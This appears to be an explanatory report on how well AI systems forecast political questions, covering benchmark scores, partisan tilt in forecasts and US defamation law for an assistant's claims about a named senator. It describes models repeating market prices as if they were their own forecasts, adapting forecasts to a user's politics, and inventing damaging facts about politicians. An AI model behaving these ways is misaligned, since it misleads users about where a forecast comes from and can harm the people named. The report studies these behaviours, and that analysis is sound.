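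ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a system can do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment pointed out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus (2026) calculated how much the hint helps in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August. ForecastBench converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, *B*, into an index equal to (1 − √*B*) × 100, so higher is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 50.

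| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models were barely better than a coin flip. With it, they improved enormously but still did worse than if they had copied it and stopped there. (The superforecasters had the price too, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect.)

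Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market. Among that many forecasters, a few will look better than the market by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

The test is somewhat harsher than Dominus's headline suggests, because it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. That price is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it.

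Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market without the correction. Dominus defends leaving it out for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, since they are the only expert human group in the test. It works less well for Cassi's system, because the institute chose it for topping the table, probably on many of the same questions.

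Other evidence suggests that AI systems add little to a market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, found that models contributed close to nothing beyond the price over 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that larger models did no better. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters beat the market before the September 2025 decision by giving a probability of 100% when traders were in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01.

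Yang, Mahns and colleagues report slightly more favourable results. They gave 23 models recent news and market prices for 1,367 events. GPT-5, the best of the five models they highlight, had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Some models beat the market when the event was still far off, then fell behind as it approached and traders reacted to news faster than the models did. Betting a dollar on each of GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per dollar.

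An assistant that repeats a market price can be useful to someone who wouldn't have looked it up, but it isn't giving a second opinion. A user who hears 70% from the assistant and is reassured to find 70% on Polymarket has counted the same evidence twice. The assistant also passes on the market's mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance before Wisconsin's August 2026 primary for governor, which David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. One such miss doesn't show that the price was unreasonable, as Kalshi's founders pointed out, but if an assistant had stated 95% as its own finding, the user wouldn't have known that the forecast came from the markets.

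There is probably no prediction market for Senator Petrie's vote on the Freight Inspection Act, so the scores of systems that had a market price to start from are weak evidence of how well an assistant would do on that question. The score of 51.5 for models without a price may be too pessimistic, though, because those models had no search tools.

### Forecasting systems and ordinary chatbots

The AI systems that rival superforecasters are more elaborate than the chatbots most people use. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards irrelevant or outdated results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and produces the final number. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring Metaculus contest among bots, runs several news and research services in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. Someone who types a question into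 a chatbot gets one answer from one model, perhaps after a quick search.

Some of Metaculus's own bots are closer to that. Each uses one model, a summary of the news and a fixed prompt. Following the prompt, the model considers how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, and then gives a probability. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these simple bots came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best one came 18th, by Metaculus's count. Rivals' more elaborate designs probably explain part of that fall, but many rivals also used newer models. Of the ten best-placed outside builders who answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, while the best simple bot used GPT-5.1.

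Combining forecasts also helps. The best bot alone in the spring contest scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. Adding many weaker bots made the team worse.

A plain model with a good prompt can forecast with some skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a Metaculus graph on which off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users by May, but were still well short of the professionals. Nobody in these contests tested a consumer app on its default settings by asking it a question once without specifying a deadline. The evidence for parity comes from purpose-built systems, and an ordinary chatbot's answer is probably worse by an unknown amount.

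In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral judge. The systems' advantage comes partly from doing tedious research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. Few human forecasters would do this, and a chatbot giving a quick reply may not either.

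### Scores on political questions

Neither the ForecastBench announcement nor Metaculus's analysis of the spring contest gives a separate score for politics. Some academic papers do, but they test single models, usually without search, on a few dozen political questions each.

The largest set comes from *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The scores below cover questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. Of these, 64 were political, or 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

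| Model | Training data ends | Brier score, politics | Brier score, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.165 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.183 | 0.186 |
| Qwen 32B | October 2023 | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B | October 2023 | 0.220 | 0.234 |

Most of the models forecast politics about as accurately as other topics. The paper treats all these questions as falling after the models' training, but the second column shows that this is true only of Opus 4.1 and the two Qwen models. The model with the best political score also has the latest training data, which could have included some of the results. Opus 4.1 did best among the models without that problem. It scored 0.183 on all topics, a small improvement on the 0.216 scored by a rule that gives every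 question the same probability, equal to the share that turned out yes.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, and Nel lists elections among its strong categories. It got 75% of the 24 election questions right, with a Brier score of 0.172. Only five of those questions resolved yes, so always answering no would have been right 79% of the time, and giving every question a 21% chance of yes would have scored 0.165. Both results are slightly better than the model's, although the second relies on a yes rate nobody knew in advance.

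A search might be expected to help, but Karkar and Chopra's results on 25 political questions are mixed. Adding up to ten news snippets raised GPT-5 from 64% right to 72% and DeepSeek-R1 from 64% to 68%. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 68% to 64% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 68%. Each question is worth four percentage points, so no model moved by more than two questions. (The accuracy figures are safer than the paper's Brier scores. In its examples, a "no" comes with a confidence of 0.34 in one case and 0.85 in another, which makes it unclear whether the number is the chance of a yes.)

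Their examples of errors are more informative than the averages. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model predicted no with 85% confidence, citing precedent. Given headlines suggesting that such tariffs were likely, it switched to yes, which was wrong. A headline about what a government may do is weak evidence that the government will do it by a deadline. An assistant that searches for news about Petrie could make the same mistake with a headline that she is "open to" the bill.

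All of these models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 tested forecasters on the same large set of races. Democrats won the House, and *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that they took the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Nobody appears to have published Brier scores for AI systems' forecasts of these races yet, so the available scores are for people, markets and statistical models.

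Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the election for 16 races. The superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, where lower is better. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which later happened. About two fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. The 16 results are also far from independent, because the races were all held on the same day.

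The best source for an assistant to repeat depended on the date. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, then did better near the end as polls became stale. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his own poll-based model beat both big markets on control of the Senate on every one of the last 95 days. Those 95 days amount to one test, because they share a single outcome and the model was more optimistic about the Democrats than the markets were throughout.

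The closest thing to a scored test of AI forecasts uses synthetic polls, in which a computer generates the answers that voters might give. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 percentage points in the margin across 14 Senate races, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells real surveys, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The comparison also tests simulated voters, which is different from asking an assistant to read the polls and give a probability.

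Two informal tests asked chatbots who would win. In one, Opper, an AI company, asked four models by mid-July, and all four expected Republicans to keep the Senate. After seeing the others' answers, Claude Fable 5 wrote that the agreement "reflects the strength of the underlying evidence rather than groupthink". All four were wrong. Their pick was plausible, since the markets averaged only slightly better than even odds of a Democratic Senate between late May and the election. But odds that close didn't justify confidence, and because the models had learned from similar text, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts.

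In October, for a partisan newsletter post titled *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own election model. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. When Wheeler took those sources away, six of the ten predicted a Republican Senate, so the correct answers seem to have come largely from the polls and markets. Wheeler also demanded a single answer with no hedging, so a chatbot whose estimate of the Democrats' chances was 51% would get the same credit as one whose estimate was 95%.

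## Do the errors favour one party?

In the informal tests by Opper and Wheeler, the chatbots that got the 2026 Senate result wrong had all picked the Republicans. Research on the politics of AI models mostly reports a lean to the left, so these errors are in the opposite direction. But they all concern a single result, so they can't show that a model's errors generally favour one party.

People use "political bias" to mean three things. Opinion lean means a model expresses views closer to one party's, for example by arguing for gun control. Uneven treatment means it handles users or topics differently. For example, in 2024 Claude 3 Haiku would predict how many voters liked Donald Trump but declined to do the same for Kamala Harris. A later section covers developers' tests of even-handedness, which look for this kind of difference. Party tilt means a model's forecasts consistently err in the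 same party's favour across many questions.

If a model's opinions lean towards one party, that doesn't prove its forecasting errors favour that party. A political scientist who votes for Democrats can still forecast a Republican win, and a model whose answers favour stricter rail safety rules can still give Senator Petrie only a 30% chance of voting for them. A model with no detectable opinions could also make errors that favour one party, perhaps because its training data covered one party's campaign better.

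A model's opinions may not even carry over from one format to another. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. The models' left-wing answers to questionnaires didn't predict their votes, which agreed most with the recommendations of centrist parties. Questionnaire answers are presumably an even worse guide to how a model expects Petrie to vote.

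### Measuring party tilt

To measure party tilt, take a set of questions and code each outcome by the party it favours. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome favouring party A, and let *o* be 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Then

tilt towards A = average of (*p* − *o*)

If the forecasts for outcomes favouring party A average 62%, and 55% of those outcomes occur, the tilt is 7 percentage points towards A.

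The coding matters because a question may ask about either party's success. In this invented example, party B wants the tax bill and party A opposes it:

| Question | Forecast of yes | Chance given to A's side | Did A's side win? | Error towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will A's candidate win the Senate race? | 80% | 80% | No | +80 |
| Will B's tax bill pass? | 30% | 70% | Yes | −30 |
| Will the Senate confirm A's nominee? | 90% | 90% | Yes | −10 |
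| Will B's candidate become governor? | 40% | 60% | No | +60 |

The errors average 25 points towards A. Whoever runs the test should decide which party each outcome favours before seeing the forecasts, and should leave out questions whose outcomes favour neither, such as whether Congress will approve a commemorative coin.

Tilt is separate from accuracy. A forecaster who gives A's side a 90% chance every time it loses and a 10% chance every time it wins has a terrible Brier score of 0.81, but zero tilt if A's side wins half the time. The Brier score squares each error, which removes its direction, so a test needs both the Brier score and the tilt.

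Testing for a partisan tilt also takes many questions. With 100 unrelated questions and forecasts averaging 62%, luck alone can easily produce an apparent tilt of about five points, so a tilt of seven would be weak evidence. With 400, luck usually produces only two or three points, so a tilt of seven would be hard to dismiss.

However, election results are correlated. Someone who had copied the market's near-even odds on control of the Senate every day in 2026 would show a tilt towards the Republicans on that question, even without a partisan motive.

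One way around this is to compare the assistant with a market on the same questions. If the market's probability is *m*, the difference between their errors is (*p* − *o*) − (*m* − *o*), which equals *p* − *m*. The outcome cancels, so a landslide that surprises everyone no longer distorts the result. This comparison shows only whether the assistant favours one party more than traders do, and traders may also favour one.

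### The evidence from 2024

No published study appears to have measured whether an assistant's forecasts of votes or election results favour one party. The most direct evidence concerns how well models predicted voters' opinions of the candidates.

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) analysed predictions that nine versions of AI models made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search. The prompt asked each model to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, would view a candidate favourably and what percentage unfavourably.

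The researchers compared the answers with five ordinary polls from July to October 2024, drawn at random from a larger archive. Averaged over the campaign, all nine models overpredicted Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Web search didn't consistently help.

The errors for Trump were mostly smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. The models put his favourability about 5 to 8 points below the figures from Quinnipiac and Gallup. They put it above the figures from Ipsos and CNN, and 10 to 15 points above the figure from a poll for ABC News. The models agreed with each other much more about Trump than about Harris.

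This looks like a tilt towards the Democrats, as Parikh and colleagues say, with three caveats. The models were predicting what the public thinks, and these predictions may differ from the opinions the models would give as their own. The much larger errors for Harris may reflect a lack of information about her, since Trump had a decade of heavy coverage and Harris entered the race only in July. The results also depend on which polls the predictions are compared with.

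The benchmark is weak because the prompt asked about people who would vote in November, but three of the five polls sampled adults in general, and the earliest took place more than three months before the election. The exit poll would have been a better benchmark.

A study of one Democrat and one Republican also can't show whether the models were wrong about Harris in particular or about Democrats in general. The original prompts also asked about Joe Biden, but the analysis is mainly about Harris and Trump. If the models had overpredicted Biden's favourability by as much as Harris's, a shortage of coverage would be a less convincing explanation, because the press had covered Biden for decades.

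Refusals may also have affected the results, because the researchers had to leave out models that didn't give usable percentages, and the rest may have been unusually confident. A model's average can also differ a lot from the answer a particular user gets. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably, which was below the polls.

The predictions came from a larger dataset, described in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). A team mostly from MIT put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred a forecast from other answers.

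They asked each model to predict how all voters would answer an exit poll question, and then how Harris voters and Trump voters would answer it. Suppose a model predicts that crime will be the most important issue for 20% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 30% of voters overall. If *w* is the share of voters who support Harris, then

20*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 30

so *w* is 0.75. The model has implied that three quarters of voters support Harris without ever being willing to forecast the election.

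GPT-4o's predictions should imply roughly the same split between Harris and Trump voters on every exit poll question, because there is only one electorate. Instead, the split depended on the topic. On issues such as education, immigration or climate change, its predictions for all voters were closer to its predictions for Harris voters. On questions about the candidates, how well the government worked or whether life would be better for the next generation, they were closer to its predictions for Trump voters. Sometimes no split could produce its predictions. For example, it predicted that the share of all voters expecting a better life for the next generation would be smaller than the share among Harris, Trump or Biden voters separately.

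An auditor could therefore have found a tilt towards either party by choosing the right topics. Cen and colleagues didn't compare the implied forecasts with the election result. Other models behaved differently from GPT-4o. All the models predate July 2024, so there is little evidence on whether current assistants have a tilt.

### Which way invented facts lean

A forecast can also favour one party if the model bases it on invented facts. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, tested whether invented claims lean towards one side. They asked four small or older models to answer a question about each of 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, using only that article. One program flagged sentences that the article didn't support, and another labelled them as left-leaning or right-leaning.

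In answers about left-leaning and right-leaning articles, the program labelled 67.5% of unsupported sentences as left-leaning. For right-leaning articles alone, the figure was still 63.2%. Only 7.8% of GPT-4o-mini's sentences were unsupported, compared with 21.3% for DeepSeek's model, but its unsupported sentences leaned left nearly as often. A model that makes fewer errors may therefore still make errors that lean left.

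The labels are the weak point because the program had to call every sentence left or right, even a bland one. It had learned from whole articles, which give far more clues than a single sentence, and its F1 score in testing was 0.74. Wang and colleagues argue that random mistakes would hide a lean rather than create one. That is true if the program is equally accurate for both sides, but they concede that they can't rule out a difference. Labelling the sentences that the articles did support would help. If a similar share of those were labelled left-leaning, that would suggest that the program itself favours the left.

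Even a real lean in wording might not bias forecasts towards the same party. For example, the program would probably give a left-leaning label to an invented sentence about Republicans planning to cut a popular health programme. A model that relied on that sentence might overestimate the chance that the cut passes, which is an error in the Republicans' favour.

The study's results on uncertainty may matter more for a question about Petrie, because models tend to have little information about an obscure senator's position on a freight bill. In the three models whose internal probabilities the researchers could fully inspect, invented sentences were more common when the model was less certain about its next words. In two of the three, invented sentences were also more likely to lean left when the model was less certain.

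### How far models' opinions lean

The evidence that models' opinions lean towards one party is much stronger. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) turned real requests for writing help into 2.49 million test prompts on 212 issues, and used a sample of them to test eight models from late 2024. It could compare the models with US voters on 20 of the issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposes a policy) to +1 (everyone supports it), the models were on average about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters.

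The voter data came from volunteers on a website, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole. They also can't say what causes the lean. A model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness, without reference to any party.

While building the test, the researchers discarded six groups of real prompts about future events, including one about who might win the next UK election. The results therefore don't cover forecasts, although the discarded prompts show that people ask for them.

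Ordinary users perceive a lean too. In a US survey, 10,007 people made about 180,000 comparisons between answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw less slant on average when the models were instructed to be more neutral. Perceived slant depends partly on the reader, but a company that wants both parties' supporters to trust its assistant has reason to care about it.

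A small average lean can result from strong positions in opposite directions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on the same bills as members of Congress, decide the same cases as Supreme Court justices and answer the same survey questions as voters. The models' votes on 1,221 bills spread them across most of the gap between the two parties, but their answers to 46 survey questions put every model on the Democratic side. Individual models also varied by topic. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing.

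If opinions do affect forecasts, the effect could vary by topic in the same way. A model might tilt ten points towards the Democrats on healthcare bills and ten points towards the Republicans on policing bills. Its overall tilt would be about zero if the test had equal numbers of each, so a good test should also report the tilt for each topic.

### Where a tilt could come from

Parikh and colleagues' most developed explanation for the errors about Harris is uneven news coverage, but they didn't test it. If a model was trained on thousands of articles about one candidate's supporters and few about another's, its estimates of how many supporters each has may be wrong. Web search might not correct this, because it draws on much of the same coverage. To test this explanation, researchers could give a model equally detailed information about both candidates and see whether the error shrinks.

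A model's own opinions could also affect its forecasts, much as fans overrate their team. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to answer questions helpfully. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the political opinions of three models before and after tuning. Two started near the centre and the third somewhat to the left on one of the two surveys, but after tuning all three were close to strong Democrats. If opinions affect forecasts, the tuned models' forecasts should favour Democrats more than the base models' do, but nobody appears to have checked this. The 2026 Senate errors are slight evidence against a strong effect, since the models presumably had left-leaning opinions and still picked the Republicans.

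An assistant might also adapt its forecast to the user's politics. Cen and colleagues added statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican" to their questions, and GPT-4o's answers changed more with the user's party than with other personal details. But they measured text similarity, so the changes may have been mostly in wording and emphasis. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets from members of Congress to find a pattern inside a model that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing this pattern changed what the model wrote. These results make adaptation plausible, but neither study tested whether forecasts change.

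Tests that don't tell the assistant about the user's politics would miss this problem. Suppose the true chance of a Democratic win is 70%, and an assistant says 80% to Democrats, 60% to Republicans and 70% to anyone who hasn't mentioned their politics. An auditor with a new account would find no bias, but Democrats and Republicans would each get a forecast too favourable to their own side.

The last possibility is that a model tends to predict yes regardless of party, which produces errors mainly for whichever party is in opposition. Suppose members of the governing party vote yes 95% of the time, members of the opposition vote yes 30% of the time, and a model wrongly predicts yes for one in five of the no votes. It will be wrong about 1% of the governing party's votes and 14% of the opposition's. The model will also overestimate the government's chances of passing its bills.

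Researchers have tested this tendency more than the others, though not on political forecasts. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models, the total was too high by 4 to 17 points on average. It was 5 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

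Cho and Koshiyama describe an excess as optimism, but their score treats success and failure alike. A model that gave success a 95% chance and failure 5% would be very optimistic, yet it would score zero because the two probabilities add up to 100%. The score measures a tendency to give too high a probability to whatever event the question names, which is close to a tendency to say yes.

In elections, the wording can therefore create an apparent party tilt. A model might give 57% when asked whether Democrats will win and 53% when asked whether Republicans will, although only one of them can. The second answer implies a 47% chance for the Democrats, so people who ask only one of the questions will get different impressions of who is ahead. Asking both and averaging the two Democratic figures gives 52%.

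The excess disappeared when a scenario stated the base rate, but the model then only had to repeat a number from the prompt. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of the excess.

Some models tend to answer no instead. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lean towards no in English, using questions about legal texts. In Barmettler's referendum test, two models voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. If this tendency carried over to forecasts, it would cause errors mainly in forecasts about the governing party.

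The European Parliament simulation predicted too many yes votes and was least accurate for the far-right group, whose members seldom vote yes. A tendency to predict yes might explain part of this uneven accuracy, though the errors could look like bias against the right. Votes in the US Congress will soon make it possible to distinguish the two explanations, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will decide which bills reach the floor. If a model tends to predict yes, its errors should shift from Democratic members to Republican ones, whereas a model biased towards one party should keep favouring that party.

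## When can a prediction about a named politician be defamatory?

Telling someone that Senator Petrie will probably vote no is very unlikely to defame her, even if she then votes yes. Giving a reason for the forecast carries more legal risk. If an assistant adds "because she took money from the industry", it is making a claim about something Petrie has already done, and she may be able to sue if the assistant made it up.

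Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The details vary between US states. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case about Google's AI tools, Judge Adams (2026) lists five elements. The statement must be defamatory, which roughly means that it would make people think worse of the person. Someone must have communicated it to a third party, which lawyers call publication even if only one person receives it. It must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and there must be an injury. For some kinds of statement, traditionally including accusations of serious crime, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a financial loss in Delaware.

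The volunteer from the rail safety group is a third party, so a single chatbot reply to her could count as publication. If she prints the claim on a leaflet, she publishes it again, and Petrie could sue her too. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, imagines a reporter who asks an AI tool about a football player and prints the answer, which is about another player with the same name. The first player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. In a similar real case, Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023 after its Bing search engine confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration. Legislators often share surnames, and an assistant that mixes up two of them could attribute one member's conviction to the other.

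### Facts, opinions and forecasts

The leading US case on opinion is Milkovich v. Lorain Journal, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. A newspaper column had suggested that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach in Ohio, lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was the columnist's opinion. The Court refused to exempt everything labeled as opinion from defamation law. It reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied, and that it does Jones about as much damage as calling him a liar outright.

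The Court still kept two protections. On matters of public concern, a plaintiff can't win a lawsuit over a statement that nobody could prove false, at least against the news media. The Constitution also protects statements that no reasonable person would take as fact, such as obvious exaggeration. The claim about Milkovich had neither protection, because a court could compare his testimony with evidence of what happened at the match.

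No evidence available today could disprove "Petrie will probably vote no next week", and a yes vote next week wouldn't disprove it either. Voting no on a freight bill is also respectable for a senator, so the forecast is unlikely to lower anyone's opinion of Petrie, except perhaps that of rail safety campaigners.

Accusations can count as opinion too, depending on the words. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Defeats Texas Defamation Claims in Email Integrity Attack* (2026) reports that Fiberwave, a telecom company, sued AT&T for accusing it of illegal kickbacks. The Texas Business Court ruled for AT&T because its statements were "not objectively verifiable". An accusation of kickbacks sounds like something evidence could prove or disprove, so an AI company would be unwise to rely on this ruling to defend a different accusation in different words.

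A forecast can also be defamatory. "Petrie will probably be indicted by the spring" is about the future, but most readers would take it to mean that she has committed a crime and that prosecutors have evidence of it. "There is a 70% chance that Petrie took a bribe" gives a probability for a past event, so it isn't a forecast, and the number works much like "in my opinion" in the Jones example.

### Three answers about Senator Petrie

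Suppose the assistant has concluded that Petrie will probably vote no. It could give the volunteer a sourced answer, a suggestive one or an accusing one. The last column shows how a US court would probably view each sentence.

| Answer | Sentence | Probable view |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced | "There is a 70% chance that Petrie votes no." | A forecast, which nobody can prove false today |
| Sourced | "She told a local paper last month that the bill would cost small railroads too much." | A fact, and a true one |
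| Sourced | "She voted for a weaker inspection bill two years ago." | A fact; probably not defamatory even if wrong, because either vote is respectable |
| Suggestive | "Petrie will probably vote no." | A forecast |
| Suggestive | "She cares more about railroads than about safety." | Probably an opinion, and common in political argument |
| Suggestive | "Anyone who has seen her bank statements knows why." | Implies corruption without stating it; could be defamatory |
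| Accusing | "Petrie will probably vote no because she took money from the industry." | A forecast joined to a claim of fact; could be defamatory if she took no money |
| Accusing | "A railroad paid for her family's holiday in return for her vote." | An accusation of bribery; defamatory if false |

The forecast is essentially the same in all three answers. The volunteer would also get nothing useful from the bank statements or the holiday if the model had made them up, so she loses nothing when the model leaves them out.

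"Took money from the industry" could mean a bribe or lawful campaign donations. If public filings show that railroad executives gave $12,000 to Petrie's campaign, an assistant can report that. The word "because" adds a claim about her motive, which nobody can look up. US courts often treat a guess about motive as opinion if the writer states the true facts behind it, since readers can then judge the guess for themselves. Under Milkovich, that protection can fail if the facts are wrong or incomplete. It is therefore much riskier to invent a donation, even if the inference drawn from it is reasonable, than to draw an unfair inference from a real one.

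A person who repeats an accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they attribute it, although there are exceptions, such as fair reports of court proceedings. When a language model writes "critics say that Petrie sold her vote", it may have invented both the accusation and the critics.

### Actual malice

Petrie would face a further obstacle because she holds public office. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a city commissioner in Alabama sued the newspaper over an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got some details wrong. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win damages for false statements about their official conduct only if they prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

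The term "actual malice" is misleading, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove spite. Carelessness isn't enough, though. Recklessness usually means that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement and published it anyway. The plaintiff also needs clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than in most civil cases.

Adams explains that anyone suing an organisation must eventually prove actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not just in the organisation in general. If a politician sues a newspaper, lawyers can question the reporter and the editor about what they knew. But nobody at a chatbot's company reads its claim about Petrie before the volunteer does, so it is far from clear who the responsible individuals are.

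The rule protects statements about Petrie much more than statements about the people around her. The invented story about the holiday might name a railroad manager as the person who paid for it. The manager is probably a private figure, and most states let private figures win by proving negligence, so an answer about a senator's vote could give the manager a better case than the senator has.

Some politicians and judges want to abolish the actual malice rule. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had sued CNN (Techdirt, *actual malice*). Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the rule again when the Court turned the case down, but the rule still stands. It doesn't always end a politician's lawsuit early. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a suit against Fox News by Gavin Newsom, the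 governor of California.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first US court to give detailed reasons in an AI defamation case ruled for the AI company. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. When the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it told him that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

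OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a judge to end a case even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The court denied it without explanation. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Judge Tracie Cason granted it in May 2025. Lambert describes three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

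One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the reply contained warnings and contradictions. Riehl testified that he didn't believe it at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had no evidence that the company was even negligent, and as a prominent commentator he needed to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI knew its product could invent things and still marketed it as a research tool. This argument failed because he couldn't show that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular reply was probably false.

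The remaining ground was damages. Walters admitted that the reply hadn't harmed him, and Riehl was the only person who had received it.

The facts of the case were about as favourable to an AI company as they could be. The volunteer, by contrast, might believe the claim about Petrie's holiday, put it in a newsletter and send it to 5,000 people the week before an election. Lambert lists several questions that the ruling leaves open, including what happens when many people receive a false statement, when a reader believes it, or when the plaintiff has already told the company about it. Cason's ruling also comes from a single trial court.

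### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he attributes to its AI tools. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he took part in the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot. Google doesn't contend that any of the 22 statements were true. On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. Starbuck had settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025.

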